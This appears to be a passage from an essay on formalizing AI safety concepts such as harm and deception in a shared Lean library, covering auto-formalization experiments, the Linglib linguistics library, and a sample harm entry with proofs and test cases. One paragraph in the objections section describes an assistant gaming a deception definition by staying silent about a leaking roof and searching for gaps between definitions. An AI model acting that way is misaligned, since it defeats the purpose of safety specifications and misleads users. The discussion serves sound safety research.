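Lean accepted the faulty rule. An agent later failed repeatedly to prove a theorem that depended on it, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert then traced the problem to the missing condition. An error in a definition of deception would be harder to trace, since no textbook has the correct version.

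*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having each write definitions for eight mathematical theories, working from either the textbook's own words or a clarified version. Another AI agent then used the definitions to state 410 later results. A set of definitions for a theory passed if the agent could state everything in that theory without a workaround.

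| Model | Sets that passed, textbook wording | Sets that passed, clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 43.8% |
| Average of all five models | 40% | 77.5% |

The improvement suggests that vague wording causes more of the failures than weakness in writing Lean. However, Pan and colleagues clarified the definitions after looking at the later results, and added edge cases those results needed. Whoever writes the first formal definition of harm won't know what people will later want to prove with it.

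An early check found many of the bad definitions. An AI judge that saw only the definitions correctly predicted whether they would pass 65% of the time, hardly better than the 62% it would have scored by always predicting success. When it also saw formal statements of some basic properties, it was right 85% of the time. The check didn't require proofs of these properties, and stating and judging them cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. People building a safety library could do the same by stating simple facts about deception early. However, the experiment measured whether definitions were usable, and most people could still reject a usable definition of deception.

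Other researchers are working on how to organise such libraries. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that finds missing definitions and makes incompatible ones work together, without changing mathematics that people have already approved. *AutoformBench* (2026) warns that code can pass Lean's kernel and still be too badly organised or too hard to maintain for a library like Mathlib.

### A library that keeps rival theories

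In linguistics, as in AI safety, each paper tends to define its own terms from scratch. Linglib (2026), a Lean library for linguistics modelled on Mathlib, is an attempt to solve this problem. Unlike Mathlib, it deliberately includes competing theories. It keeps them separate from the observations they are supposed to explain, such as how speakers understand a sentence. A theory can't refer to these observations, so the same observations can be used to test all the competing theories.

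Tense is the most developed example. "John said Mary was sick" can mean that she was sick when John spoke or that she had been sick earlier. Linglib contains nine theories of how this works, and a theory counts as explaining an observation only if someone has proved that the observation follows from it. All nine explain the basic facts, but none explains all 22 recorded observations. The smallest combination that covers all 22 has five theories. Some of the comparisons prove less than they seem to. For example, a theorem that five theories use different mechanisms appears to compare only the labels that the library's writers gave them.

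The entry on number words is closer to what a disputed safety term would need. Some linguists think that "three" means "at least three", and others think that it means "exactly three". Linglib's *Numeral Embedding Semantics* works out the consequences of both definitions:

| Sentence | Situation | "At least three" | "Exactly three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't have three children | He has two | True | True |
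| John doesn't have three children | He has four | False | True |
| John has exactly three children | He has four | False | False |
| Read three books! | Someone reads five | Obeyed | Disobeyed |

The library also contains proofs about where the definitions agree. Under both definitions, "only three" means exactly three. Evidence can then count for or against a definition. For example, children tend to reject "Two horses jumped" when three did, which supports the exact meaning.

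Linglib is, by its own description, an "experiment" that may contain inaccuracies. It covers about 100 languages, has grown to more than 700 files, and was still receiving updates in September 2026, according to Reservoir (2026), an index of Lean packages. This doesn't show whether linguists will adopt it. Its method suits defining deception, because researchers can ask people whether a seller who stayed silent about a defect deceived the buyer. But the answers only establish how people use the word. A government might want to forbid an AI assistant from hiding a defect even if most people wouldn't call that deception.

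### A sample entry for "harm"

A library entry for harm could follow the same pattern, with two rival definitions, a theorem that connects them and a set of test cases. To keep the example small, it covers one action in fully known circumstances. It has these parameters:

- `m` is the causal model, and `outcome m x` is what happens if the action is `x`.
- `u` gives the utility of an outcome for the person concerned.
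- `base` is a default action, and `d` is a default utility.
- `a` is the action that actually happened.

In simplified notation, the definitions of Richens and colleagues and of Beckers and colleagues become:

```
HarmVsAction m u base a :=
  max(0, u(outcome m base) - u(outcome m a))

HarmVsUtility m u d a :=
  if u(outcome m a) ≥ d then 0, else
  the largest min(d, u(o')) - u(outcome m a)
  over all better outcomes o' that a prevented
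  (0 if there are none)
```

"Prevented" here refers to Beckers and colleagues' test of actual causation.

The two definitions give the same amount of harm whenever the default utility is what the default action would have produced:

```
theorem same_if_defaults_match :
  HarmVsUtility m u (u(outcome m base)) a
    = HarmVsAction m u base a
```

The proof has two cases. Write d for the utility that the default action would have produced.

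1. If the actual utility is at least d, both definitions give 0.
2. If the actual utility is lower, `HarmVsAction` is d minus the actual utility. The default action would have led to a better outcome with utility d, so `a` prevented that outcome, and `HarmVsUtility` is at least as large. It can't be larger, because it never measures a loss from above d.

The test cases record what most people say, independently of either definition. Here being alive has utility 1, being dead has utility 0, and d is 1. `HarmVsAction` counts all causal paths.

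| Case | Default | Common judgement | `HarmVsAction` | `HarmVsUtility` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who would have recovered untreated dies from an allergy to Treatment 2 | No treatment | Harm | 1 | 1 |
| A heart attack kills Batman just before a cannonball hits him | No heart attack | Harm | 0 | 1 |
| An officer lets a soldier drown whom a marksman would have shot during a rescue | A rescue attempt | No harm | 0 | 1 |
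| A patient dies on Treatment 1 who would also have died untreated but lived on Treatment 2 | No treatment | Disputed | 0 | 1 |

Each definition fails one of the tests that have a clear answer. In all three cases where the definitions disagree, the default action leads to a death, which has utility 0, while d is 1. The theorem shows what the dispute is about. For example, someone who objects to the verdict about Treatment 1 has to argue about whether that patient should be compared with a survivor or with an untreated patient.

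The theorem also explains why the two definitions gave different figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues set d to 1 for everyone. Their figures would match those of Richens and colleagues if d were 1 only for patients who would have recovered untreated and 0 for the others.

A specification could then name a definition and all its inputs, and a reader could look up which tests the definition fails. Supplying `m` for a real assistant would still require a model of the users and of everything else that affects what happens to them.

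### Objections to standard definitions

A library could make a poor definition permanent. Mathlib's contributors were able to replace ordered monoids because they could change all the library code that used them. Nobody could do the same for every contract, regulation and trained model that relied on a definition of harm. Version numbers would let a contract keep its original meaning, but would also keep the poor definition in force. Keeping rival definitions side by side is a better protection, as long as nobody declares one official before it has passed a wide range of tests, but a guarantee under one definition may be useless to someone who needs another.

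The library's funders might influence its definitions. AI developers have the most money and the most to gain from lenient ones. A developer might propose measuring its assistant's harm against what would have happened with a rival's assistant. State funding carries risks too, as when Japanese ministries favoured Rankine's version of engineering. Donors to Mathlib don't choose its definitions, because volunteer maintainers have the final say, and a safety library could adopt the same rule. But Mathlib's maintainers have authority because they know the mathematics, and no comparable expertise settles what counts as harm. The library would need people from outside the industry, and probably a public process like those ARIA is studying. Explicit parameters would help, because critics could recalculate a company's figures with a different default, as long as the company also published its causal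 model.

Developers may also meet the wording of a definition while defeating its purpose. An assistant trained only to reduce belief misalignment could learn to say nothing about a leaking roof. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple argued that proofs are harder for an AI system to exploit than tests. This is true of the program being proved correct, but an AI system can still exploit the definition. A library with several definitions would let a developer train on one and test on the others. The causal-game account, for example, could catch the silence about the roof. If two definitions each missed 10% of bad cases independently, only 1% would escape both. However, more would escape if the system searched for gaps, and some would escape every definition in the library.

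Cheap AI might make a shared library unnecessary. In tests by Pan and colleagues, an AI model wrote the definitions for a mathematical theory for about $4, so every developer could afford its own definitions. *FormaTheoria*'s work on incompatible definitions suggests that AI could also prove which developers' definitions are equivalent. For models of processors or traffic, where people mostly agree about the ideas, this could replace much of the coordination that Mathlib needed.

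A shared library would help less with disputed ideas. Ammann points out that a proof is valuable only to the extent that other parties are willing to act on it, and they would first have to read the definitions. If twenty developers each had their own definition of deception, comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons, while comparing each definition with a common reference would take 20. AI could probably make all 190 comparisons quickly. But if two definitions disagree about whether the silent seller is deceptive, the comparison can only confirm that the two companies are promising their customers different things.
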